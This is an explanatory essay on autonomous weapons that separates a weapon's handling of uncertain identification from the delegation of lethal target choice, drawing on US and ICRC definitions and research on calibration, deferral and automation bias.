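# Autonomous weapons: handling uncertainty versus delegating the decision to kill

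## Autonomous weapons and the two questions asked about them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The best-known examples are the defensive guns that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles approaching its ships. Newer designs fly over land and search for something to attack. Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The debate involves two questions, which people often treat as one. The first is what the machine does when its information is poor. The second is whether anyone should let a machine decide which person or object it attacks.

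Suppose an army launches a loitering weapon, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The commander sends it to hunt enemy tanks for forty minutes over a square of countryside ten kilometres on a side. Its software compares camera and heat-sensor data with a target profile, a stored description of enemy tanks. After twenty minutes, the sensors detect a tracked vehicle under some trees. The hull is about the right size and the engine is warm, but branches cover the place where a turret would be. The software estimates a 0.6 probability that the vehicle is a tank. It could also be an excavator from a nearby quarry, with a driver in the cab.

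What does the weapon do now? It could dive anyway, keep circling for a better angle, send the picture to an operator and wait for an answer, or abort, which means ending the engagement before it applies any force. Engineers and commanders settle this in advance. They might set a confidence threshold, an estimated probability of correct identification below which the machine may not engage. Everything that they build in for such cases is the weapon's uncertainty handling. ("Unsure" is shorthand here for a low number, or for sensor data unlike anything the designers planned for. A machine need not have doubts in the way a gunner has them.)

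Another question is who chose this vehicle. The commander chose a kind of target, a place and a period of time, but nobody at headquarters has seen the vehicle. If the weapon dives, it has selected this vehicle, with whoever is inside, by comparing sensor data with a stored profile. Authorising a machine to make that selection means delegating a lethal decision to it.

Answering the question about doubt does not answer the one about authority. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, so the weapon aborts and the quarry driver survives. Ten minutes later another vehicle comes into the open, the software returns 0.99, and the weapon destroys the vehicle, which is in fact an enemy tank. The weapon handled uncertainty correctly both times, but no person chose the tank. Uncertainty can also remain when a person does choose the target. Suppose an operator watching drone video selects a tank and launches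 the weapon at it. While the weapon is in the air, the tank drives under the trees and stops beside the excavator. The seeker now detects two warm tracked vehicles, and if nobody has planned for that, the driver may die even though a person selected the target.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets and have little to do with technical sophistication.

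The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works to protect the victims of war and promotes the law that governs it. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* starts from the same two verbs and adds how the weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force, based on a generalised target profile such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The tank-hunter fits this description closely, since its commander could not have pointed on a map to the spot where it would dive.

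The two definitions differ on borderline cases such as mines. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons because they too go off in response to whatever comes near them, while the American directive excludes them. More important here, neither definition mentions uncertainty, so a tank-hunter with a threshold of 0.5 and one with a threshold of 0.99 both count equally as autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the directive, the Department of Defense sets a related design requirement. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended must terminate it or obtain further input from an operator. Whether "other limits" covers a vehicle half hidden by trees is debatable. The requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it cannot be what makes a weapon autonomous.

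A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, it may track and identify potential targets, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end, provided that the operator keeps the choice of target. The operator may select a group, but it must be a particular group, such as "those six tanks on the ridge road". A weapon told to attack "any tank of that model inside this square" is autonomous, because the operator has specified only a type of target.

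The same munition could receive either instruction. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, and the directive treats them as semi-autonomous provided that crews fire them so that only the selected target is likely to be in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew widens the search area and lets the seeker take any vehicle of the right class, the missile shifts towards the autonomous category with no change to its hardware. The international lawyer Aurel Sari describes this gradual shift in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The shift is a reason to be wary of lists that sort weapons by model name.

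Decision-support software makes recommendations but does not apply force. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, runs image recognition on drone video and satellite pictures and labels what it finds for human analysts. In the tank case, such a program at headquarters might flag the vehicle under the trees at 0.6, and an officer would look at the picture and decide whether to order an artillery strike. At least one human decision comes between the software's output and any strike. The amount of judgment involved varies, and Sari grants that automated tools can reduce the operator's role to confirming what the screen shows.

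Not everyone accepts that border. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to revise its directive within 90 days, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a revised definition should cover the software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones. In the milder version of this proposal, software counts as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets through the munitions it commands, with no operator in between. This would change little, because the present test is already based on function, and a weapon system has always included the computers and links that make the weapon work. In the stronger version, the directive would cover any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include programs that only make recommendations, and it would give up the distinction between advising an officer and replacing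 one.

### An attack from first choice to impact

In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, target selection gradually narrows the options through a series of steps, though the phrase "the machine selects the target" makes it sound like a single event. Political leaders define which sets of targets the military may consider. Staff find and study candidates, and reviewers check that each one is a lawful military objective and that attacking it fits the rules of engagement. Commanders then rank and approve the targets. Just before firing, the crew must obtain positive identification, which means establishing that what is in front of them is the approved target. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, people go through a compressed version of the same steps.

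People carry out the early steps in using the tank-hunter. They choose enemy tanks as the target category and judge that the law allows attacks on them. Engineers turn the category into a target profile that the sensors can use. The commander draws the search area, sets the forty-minute limit and considers what other vehicles are likely to be there, including quarry machinery. Somebody sets the threshold and the rule for cases below it. Then an operator activates and launches the weapon.

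From then on the machine searches the square, detects objects that might qualify and compares each with the profile. If several match, it ranks them. It then selects one, dives, and hits or misses. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, already works like this against radars, which are easier targets. It flies to a set area, looks for radars that are transmitting, checks their emissions against a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human approval. A tank parked under branches may have much less of a detectable signature than a transmitting radar. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the "cleaner" the battlefield is, the easier it is to imagine such weapons working well. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, against targets such as missiles, radars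 and warships. Hunting tanks over a working quarry, where civilians may be present, goes well beyond that.

In the NATO procedure, approving a target and identifying it are separate acts, often done by different people at different headquarters. Sari describes a system like the tank-hunter as treating a positive match as both validation and approval for the engagement. The comparison that yields 0.6 or 0.99 therefore shows how uncertain the identification is and also determines whether the system chooses this vehicle. The order to launch had already authorized that choice.

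The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which human judgement is certain to be involved, though it acknowledges that others take a different view. On the ICRC's view, the commander has begun an attack on the vehicle under the trees before any person or sensor has detected it.

### The loop, and meaningful human control

Much of the public argument uses different terms. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage nothing else. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

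Sources use these terms differently. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for supervised autonomous ones. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) instead uses "on the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, and treats the difference between these and fully autonomous weapons as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector until a commander switches it off. *Warfare* does not count this commander as on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets on its own once somebody turns it on. The American definitions also class a supervised gun like this as an autonomous weapon, but they count the person at the switch as on the loop if that person can halt an engagement.

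In the tank case, an operator on the loop who sees the picture of the vehicle under the trees can veto the attack. If the operator is slow or busy with another screen, or the radio link drops, the weapon goes ahead under whatever rule it has been given. Under deferral, the machine hands a doubtful case to a person, waits for an answer, and does not attack if none comes. Knowing that "a human is on the loop" is not enough to determine which of these rules is in force.

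Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the loop language because it suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles lack. The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In his view, people can exercise that judgement entirely before launch. He imagines a missile with an AI seeker, fired where radio links do not work. A commander has authorised force, an operator has launched the missile, and nobody can call it back, yet both have exercised judgement and the commander remains accountable. This is persuasive about responsibility, because a named person answers for the launch, but less so about who chose the particular aircraft the missile hits. The ICRC agrees that a human always makes the decision to attack, but draws the much more demanding conclusion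 that the person who activates the weapon must be able to vouch for every strike it could make, over the whole area and for the whole time.

Many critics of these weapons call the standard they want "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2023) counted dozens of states interested in a treaty against autonomous weapons that operate without it, but nobody has settled what it consists of. One could say that the tank-hunter's commander had it by choosing the target type, square and time limit, or that it requires a person to look at the vehicle under the trees before the weapon attacks. The US government rejects the phrase because, according to Horowitz, it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons would not meet. The government's own term, "appropriate", is no more exact, and the government says it is deliberately flexible.

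The thesis to be tested is that the two questions interact in practice but are logically independent, meaning that no answer to one forces an answer to the other. A weapon may handle doubt well or badly whether or not a person picked its target, so all four combinations are possible. The most obvious challenge to this thesis is deferral, where the weapon refers doubtful cases to a person. When the tank-hunter sends its picture to an operator and the operator approves the strike, a person has chosen that vehicle, so a rule about doubt has returned the decision to a human. But this happens only for vehicles that score below the threshold. The tank that scored 0.99 never reached the operator's screen. Raising the threshold sends more vehicles to a person. If it is raised until every vehicle goes to a person, no delegation is left, but the rule no longer depends on doubt. The thesis would fail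 if good enough uncertainty handling amounted to a human choice of target, or if delegating the choice made it impossible to handle doubt properly.

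## How a machine handles uncertainty

The tank-hunter's software gave the vehicle under the trees a 0.6 probability of being a tank. That number covers only the vehicle's identity, and the commander faces other unknowns. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes two layers of uncertainty. The first is what the weapon hits, which might be an enemy tank or a school bus, and the second is when and where it hits. He imagines a weapon that circles for 24 hours over 100 square miles, looking for tanks. If it finds one in an open field during a battle, there are probably no civilians nearby. If it finds the same tank driving through a town, the identification is just as correct, but the strike may kill many more people.

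The equipment may also fail, as when the radio link drops, mud covers the camera, or the enemy jams a sensor. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, listed malfunctions, software bugs, hacking, human error and changes in the environment among the reasons an autonomous system might stop doing what its operator intended. Operators can plan for failures they foresee, for example by giving a weapon a rule to follow if it loses its radio link.

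Conditions that nobody tested are harder to plan for. Scharre described autonomous systems as brittle, meaning that they may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside them, because they have no common sense to fall back on. The failure may not be apparent at the time. If the engineers trained the software without pictures of excavators, it might give the quarry's excavator a score of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.99. Trumbull adds that software which keeps learning during a mission may change its behaviour after testing.

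These four unknowns affect the decision in different ways. Doubt about identity is a question of probability. Doubt about time and place mostly concerns how much harm a strike would do. If the radio is dead, the machine loses the option of consulting an operator. Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest to handle because they make the probability itself unreliable.

### What the weapon can do

Besides diving, asking an operator or aborting, the tank-hunter could gather more information by flying to the far side of the trees or comparing the camera picture with another sensor. It could also circle until the vehicle moves or the link to the operator comes back.

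The right response depends on why the machine is uncertain. Looking from another angle helps if branches hide the place where a turret would be. It helps little if the target profile is so loose that it also fits excavators, because a clearer image of an excavator will still match. Waiting uses fuel and gives the enemy time to drive away or shoot the weapon down. Deferring to a person requires a working communications link and someone with time to look. Aborting requires neither, but designers still have to decide what an armed aircraft does afterwards.

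If a weapon carries on unless a supervisor steps in, a mistake continues until the supervisor notices it, understands it and gets a command through. Scharre called the harm a system could do in that interval its damage potential. A weapon already in its dive may strike within a few seconds, so a supervisor who needs ten seconds to respond would be too late.

### When a strike is worth the risk

How sure should the weapon be before it dives? Suppose that destroying a real tank is worth B to the side that launched the weapon, that a wrongful strike costs H on the same scale, and that holding fire is worth nothing either way. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a tank. The expected value of diving is then

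pB − (1 − p)H

Diving beats holding fire when this is greater than zero, so when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Rearranged, that gives the threshold rule:

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 0.5. If it is twenty times as bad (H = 20B), the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. For the vehicle under the trees, with p at 0.6, diving would then have an expected value of 0.6B − 8B, a loss of 7.4B.

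Only the ratio of H to B matters, which is convenient, but no test can measure it. Somebody has to put the quarry driver's life and an enemy tank on one scale. A team that picks a threshold of 0.95 without discussing the matter has in effect set H at 19B. (Whether picking that number is already the lethal decision is a question about delegation, and the law of war has its own standards of doubt, which this arithmetic does not replace.)

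In this rule, B also has to be the net value of a correct strike, after subtracting any harm to people nearby. If hitting the real tank would also bring down an occupied house, B may be negative, and then no degree of certainty about the tank justifies the dive. Doubt about time and place affects B, because at launch nobody knows whether an occupied house will be nearby.

Holding fire may also do harm. If the harm from letting a real tank go is M, perhaps because the tank is about to fire on friendly troops, the threshold falls to H / (H + B + M). With H at 20B and M at 10B, it drops from 0.95 to about 0.65. A commander under attack could therefore defend a much lower threshold than one on a routine patrol, even if both use the same rule and place the same value on the driver's life.

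The rule has a further weakness when applied to many strikes. At exactly 0.95, about one strike in twenty hits the wrong thing, which the rule allows as an average. But weapons of the same type run the same software, and Scharre worried that a flaw in one would be present in all of them, so a large number could fail at the same time. The errors might then all occur in one afternoon, before anybody could learn from the first.

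### Adding the option to ask

So far the weapon can only dive or hold fire. The standard treatment of a third option, refusing to answer or "rejecting" the case, goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes. Every mistake counts as a loss of 1, and rejecting counts as a loss of c. The program should name the more likely class unless its chance of being wrong is greater than c. With c at 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general version, in which different mistakes can have different losses. The program works out the expected loss of each possible answer and chooses the answer with the smallest, unless that loss is greater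 than the loss from rejecting, in which case it rejects.

For a weapon, hitting an excavator is a far worse mistake than sparing a tank, so the thresholds change. Let p be the probability that the target is a tank, B the benefit of hitting a tank, H the harm of hitting an excavator, and D the loss from asking an operator, through delay and the risk that the target escapes. Suppose for the moment that the operator is always right. Asking then leads to strikes on tanks but not excavators, so its expected value is pB − D. That is better than aborting when p is above D/B, and better than diving without asking when p is below 1 − D/H. If H is 20B and D is 0.1B, the weapon should abort below 0.1, ask between 0.1 and 0.995, and dive without asking only above 0.995. Without the option to ask, the threshold for diving would be about 0.95. The same calculation applies to flying round the trees for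 another look, if that look would settle the question. As D rises, the range in which the weapon should ask shrinks, and it disappears when D reaches about 0.95B.

Operators make mistakes, though. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes abstaining, where the system often falls back on a default, from deferring, where the result depends on how well the human does. Suppose the operator approves strikes on 90% of the real tanks and also on 10% of the excavators. Asking is now worth 0.9pB − 0.1(1 − p)H − D. With the same costs as before, the weapon should abort when p is below about 0.72, ask between 0.72 and 0.99, and dive without asking above that. It should now abort rather than ask about the vehicle under the trees, at 0.6, because a one-in-ten chance of the operator approving a strike on an excavator is enough to make asking worse than leaving the vehicle alone.

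### Trumbull's school buses

Applying the rule requires a value for p, which a good test result does not provide. Trumbull gives the example of a hypothetical drone that works much like the tank-hunter. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. These rates alone are not enough to work out how likely the drone is to be right when it identifies something as an armoured vehicle.

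The share of the drone's identifications that are right depends on the mix of vehicles it encounters. Trumbull does not specify a mix, so the two used here are only examples. If the drone encounters 50 armoured vehicles and 50 buses, it will on average identify 49.5 of the armoured vehicles and 5 of the buses as armoured, so about 91% of its identifications are right. If the same drone, with the same test results, encounters 5 armoured vehicles and 500 buses, it will on average identify 4.95 of the armoured vehicles and 50 of the buses as armoured, so only about 9% are right. An identification multiplies the odds that a vehicle is armoured by 9.9 (0.99 divided by 0.10), which raises even odds to a probability of about 91%, but odds of one to a hundred to only about 9%.

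With H at 20B, the threshold is about 95%, so neither case meets it. The daylight case would need just over two armoured vehicles for every bus. Engineers could try to improve the software instead, but with 500 buses and 5 armoured vehicles, it would have to mistake fewer than one bus in 2,000 for an armoured vehicle while recognising 99% of the armoured vehicles.

Trumbull's own remedy is to change how people use the drone. They could send it only at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. They could locate the schools and program the drone to stay at least 500 feet from them, since buses usually park there overnight. In a town, they could fit a smaller munition. Flying at night doesn't change the share of identifications that are correct, but it lowers H. If H is 2B for an empty bus, the threshold falls to 67%. Keeping away from schools changes the mix of objects the drone encounters.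 It might, for example, remove 490 of the 500 buses.

| What the drone encounters | Identifications that are right | Threshold | Passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 armoured vehicles, 50 buses, by day | 91% | 95% | No |
| 5 armoured vehicles, 500 buses, by day | 9% | 95% | No |
| 5 armoured vehicles, 500 buses, at night | 9% | 67% | No |
| 5 armoured vehicles, 10 buses, by day, away from schools | 83% | 95% | No |
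| 5 armoured vehicles, 10 buses, at night, away from schools | 83% | 67% | Yes |

On these figures, where buses are common, the two limits are enough only when used together. The smaller munition protects people standing near a correctly identified vehicle, which raises the net value B, but it does not protect the passengers of a bus struck by mistake.

This works only if the mission's planners know the area. An enemy or a relief agency that used school buses to evacuate a town after dark would make both assumptions false. Operators can set such limits only if designers have built in the controls, as Trumbull also points out, and the drone still selects each vehicle itself within those limits.

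### Whether the scores mean what they say

A weapon has to use its software's score in place of the true p for each vehicle, so the threshold rule is only as good as that score. Engineers call a program calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example that predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. Suppose a program gives each vehicle in a group a score of 0.97 but is right about only 80% of them. A weapon with a 0.95 threshold will attack them all, with an average loss of 3.2B per attack if H is 20B.

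Nothing in the design of these programs ensures calibration. An image classifier's last step typically turns its internal results into positive numbers that add up to one, so they look like probabilities. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examined a network that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle, and found that its scores were too close to 0 and 1. The usual fix is to take pictures with known answers, see how often each score was right, and adjust the scores to match. This assumes that later pictures will resemble the ones used for the adjustment.

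There is little public evidence on how well corrected confidence scores hold up in weapons when conditions change, but self-driving cars have a similar problem. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors on city driving data, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They used 40% of the held-out data to correct the scores and the rest to test them. They then repeated the test on the same scenes with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as heavy snow, at three levels of severity. They measured the average gap between the score and the share of detections that were right.

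For the lidar detector, the gap without correction was 15.5 percentage points in familiar conditions and 22.5 in corrupted ones. A standard correction, fitted separately for each type of object, cut the gap to 1.9 in familiar conditions and 7.1 in corrupted ones. The latter was far below the uncorrected gap but almost four times what one would expect from the familiar data. Beemelmanns and colleagues also built a correction that adjusts each detected object's score according to how unlike the training data the object is. This reduced the gap in corrupted conditions from 7.1 to 6.9, or to 6.8 in another version. It helped more when they fitted the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the gap was 3.6, compared with 5.1 under the standard correction.

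Correction helps, and some of the improvement lasts, but a gap of seven points matters a great deal when the threshold is 0.95. The gap is also an average that includes many low-scoring detections, because Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60. They stopped at 0.60 to avoid losing the rarer kinds of object altogether. A weapon would operate at the top of the scale, and these figures do not show how large the gap is there.

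A well-calibrated detector can still be inaccurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which recalibration made a detector's confidence scores more reliable in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. The review also notes that engineers often tune a threshold once, on data like the training data, and then keep it for new conditions, where it no longer guarantees any particular rate of missed objects. For the tank-hunter, good calibration in fog would mean more aborted attacks and fewer destroyed tanks, but perhaps less risk to quarry drivers.

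Recalibrating for the new conditions requires pictures taken in those conditions with known answers, and an army may have none before the fighting starts. Some methods try to recalibrate without known answers. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that existing methods of this kind start by overestimating how accurate the program will be in the new conditions, and proposes starting from a more realistic estimate.

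Research on radar images is more relevant to the tank-hunter. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle. It named 96.8% correctly in new images from the scenes used in training and 22.8% in scenes it had not been trained on, where guessing would get 2.5%. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the background alone, which still got 75.6% right in the familiar scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. Much of the apparent skill at recognising vehicles had come from the ground around them. An older collection of images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank, has the same defect. A network scored 99.1% on the full images and 73.3% with the vehicle blanked out, and an army that saw only the first score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

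Shaya also tested the network with gaps in its reference images. Thirty vehicle types had training images from two radar angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and ten types had images from 15 degrees only. When tested at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those ten types and labeled 89.5% as one of the thirty. It had done better on the ten types, at 22.4%, when no type had training images from 60 degrees. The network seems to have learned to classify anything seen from 60 degrees as one of the thirty.

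Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, which goes a little beyond the experiment. The network had to pick a name every time, and the reported results include only its choices, not its confidence scores. The results show what a weapon with no way to abstain would do, but not whether the scores would have indicated the errors.

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested whether various measures of a classifier's uncertainty were higher for a type of ship it hadn't been trained on than for the types it had. Using two collections of radar images, they left out one type at a time (cargo ships, tankers or fishing vessels) and trained classifiers on the other two. They scored each measure on a scale where 100 means it separates known from unknown types perfectly and 50 means it does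 no better than chance.

Ordinary confidence scores ranged from 42 to 75, depending on the ship type and the collection, even when Awais and colleagues took the best of six models each time. In three of the six cases they were below 50, meaning that the program tended to be more confident about ships of a type it had never been shown than about types it knew. Another common method, which switches parts of the network off at random and checks whether the answer changes, scored between 49 and 52. This was a weak test of the method, though, because they applied it only to a small final part of the network. The best results came from measuring how far an image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation, but these results varied widely. For tankers, one such measure scored 88 on one collection and 48 on the other. Distance measures were also poor at catching ordinary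 mistakes among the known types, so a designer who wants warnings about both unfamiliar ships and ordinary mistakes probably needs more than one measure.

Shaya's suggestion does not use the scores. A radar's operators know the angle from which it took an image, so they can check how far that angle is from the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This seems the most promising idea in the group, because it relies on something people know for certain. It can cover angles, seasons and types of terrain, as long as somebody has recorded them. It would not catch a vehicle that is missing from the list of candidates.

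### Whether asking a person helps

One response to unreliable scores is "learning to defer", which in computer science means training a program to pass difficult cases to a human expert and handle the rest itself. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, people were more satisfied and felt more capable when they worked on cases the program had deferred than on a random selection. In another, showing people the program's prediction anchored their judgement to it. Critics have added that the program gives no help with the cases it defers, so the human must handle the hardest ones alone.

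Pesenti and colleagues also found that programs tend to defer the kinds of case that were rare in their training data. On a set of chest X-rays where the rarer diagnosis made up 3.2% of the training images, three methods set to defer about a tenth of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The person reviewing the deferred cases therefore sees an unusual mix. To test whether this matters, the researchers had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that a program had deferred. Those who got a very lopsided set were less accurate on the class that dominated it. The most likely explanation, based on a follow-up analysis, is that people expect a fairly even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer.

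Suppose that nearly all the vehicles the tank-hunter defers to its operator are excavators. If the effect seen in galaxy sorting carries over, an operator who has rejected fifteen in a row may begin to feel that the next one ought to be a tank. Approving strikes is very different from sorting galaxies, and trained operators may not make this mistake, but a designer could at least tell them what mix to expect.

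The better-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than its record justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

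People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, and some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The data were also collected in 2022, when far fewer people had used an AI program, so the pattern may well be different today.

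A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguished good AI advice from bad. In 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials counted, against 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages understate the error rate because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for background, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

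The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%, so under-trust was much more common than over-trust in both groups. An operator of the tank-hunter could make the same mistake by overruling a correct warning that the vehicle is an excavator. Kahn and colleagues cite the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of over-trust from 2003, when two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Errors in the automated identification and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings both contributed.

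Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison cannot prove it. The groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), though the adjusted estimates account for the difference in practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An operator might make this kind of error with the vehicle that scored 0.99 and never appeared on the screen.

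Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a more alarming result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each round of a simulated drone mission, 135 participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

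People gave way in most cases in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task but seldom in the West Point study. The drone task was not designed to imitate real targeting, and the two tasks differ in many ways, but whether people could recheck the evidence seems particularly important. The cadets could look at the aircraft again and compare its wings and tail with the guide. People in the drone task could no longer see the evidence and had to rely on a memory in which they had little confidence. Those who gave way had been less sure of their first answers (49% confident on average) than those who held firm (66%).

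Other research supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. People also trust machines more on some questions than on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. They might still have trusted it on a technical question, such as the shape of a wing.

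The form of the question put to the operator can also help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which a program gave people a short list of possible answers and they made the final choice. They did better when the list grew or shrank with the program's uncertainty than when its length was fixed. The tank-hunter would send the operator just "tank" for the vehicle in the open, but "tank or excavator" for the one under the trees, so that the operator would at least know what to look for.

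But an operator who receives only one picture, with branches over the turret and the label "tank, 0.6", has no more to go on than the software had. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a mathematical model that uses information theory to estimate how much a human contributes to what a partly automated system does. Applied to autonomous weapons, the model shows that the human contribution is often small even when the human has a major role on paper. It assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and its error rates are known, and few battlefields meet those conditions. Still, it suggests that deferral is worthwhile only if the operator gets additional information, such as a second camera angle, a call to a unit that can see the quarry, or the quarry's working hours, so that the operator has a good reason to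 give a different answer from the machine's.

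## What it means to delegate a decision to kill

People in this debate use "decide" in at least three ways. Suppose a vehicle comes into the open, the tank-hunter's software returns 0.99, and the weapon dives. An engineer might say that nobody decided to destroy the vehicle, because the program only compared two numbers. The commander might say that the decision came with the launch order, and a critic might say that the machine decided. All three could be right, because they use the word differently.

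Sometimes they mean only branching, in which a program follows one set of instructions rather than another. The tank-hunter's code contains something like "if the score is above 0.95, dive; if not, keep circling". A thermostat also branches when it turns on the heating.

Delegating a decision to kill sometimes means letting a system determine which individual person or object a weapon attacks. For example, there might be twelve candidate vehicles at launch, and the software compares them with the target profile and directs the weapon at one. The system doesn't need a mind to do this, just as a conscription lottery determines who goes to war without having one.

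Deciding to kill can also mean judging, for reasons, that a killing is justified. A gunner makes this kind of judgment when he holds fire because a tank's crew seem to be climbing out to surrender. He could have concluded otherwise, and he can explain his conclusion afterwards.

The case against delegating the decision to kill requires only that the machine settles who dies, not that it judges who should. Nobody objects to branching alone, since a homing missile's software branches all the way to a target that a pilot picked. A paper on "killer robots" from the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford describes such a weapon as one that can sense, identify, track and destroy a target by itself. That description doesn't require the machine to have reasons. Defenders of the weapons often reply that software has no intentions and cannot weigh a life, and critics invite this reply when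 they talk as if the machine had made up its mind. If the defenders are right, the machine does not judge, but it may still settle who dies.

*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) similarly distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously if nobody oversees its choices as it makes them, even though people set the framework for those choices. It would have autonomy only if it could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. Bellaby thinks such a weapon would be too unpredictable for military use because it might ignore its orders. So armies have reason to avoid machines that judge, even though they have reason to want ones that settle whom to attack. Some researchers hope to get the results of judgement from a machine that doesn't judge, for example by adapting the laws of war and the rules of engagement into a form that software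 can apply. If they succeeded, the weapon might spare everyone a conscientious soldier would spare, but it would do so by branching on programmed conditions, and it would still settle whom to attack.

### Doing the work and having the last word

Two spell-checkers may use the same dictionary to find doubtful words. If one underlines those words and the other replaces them, only the second has authority over the text.

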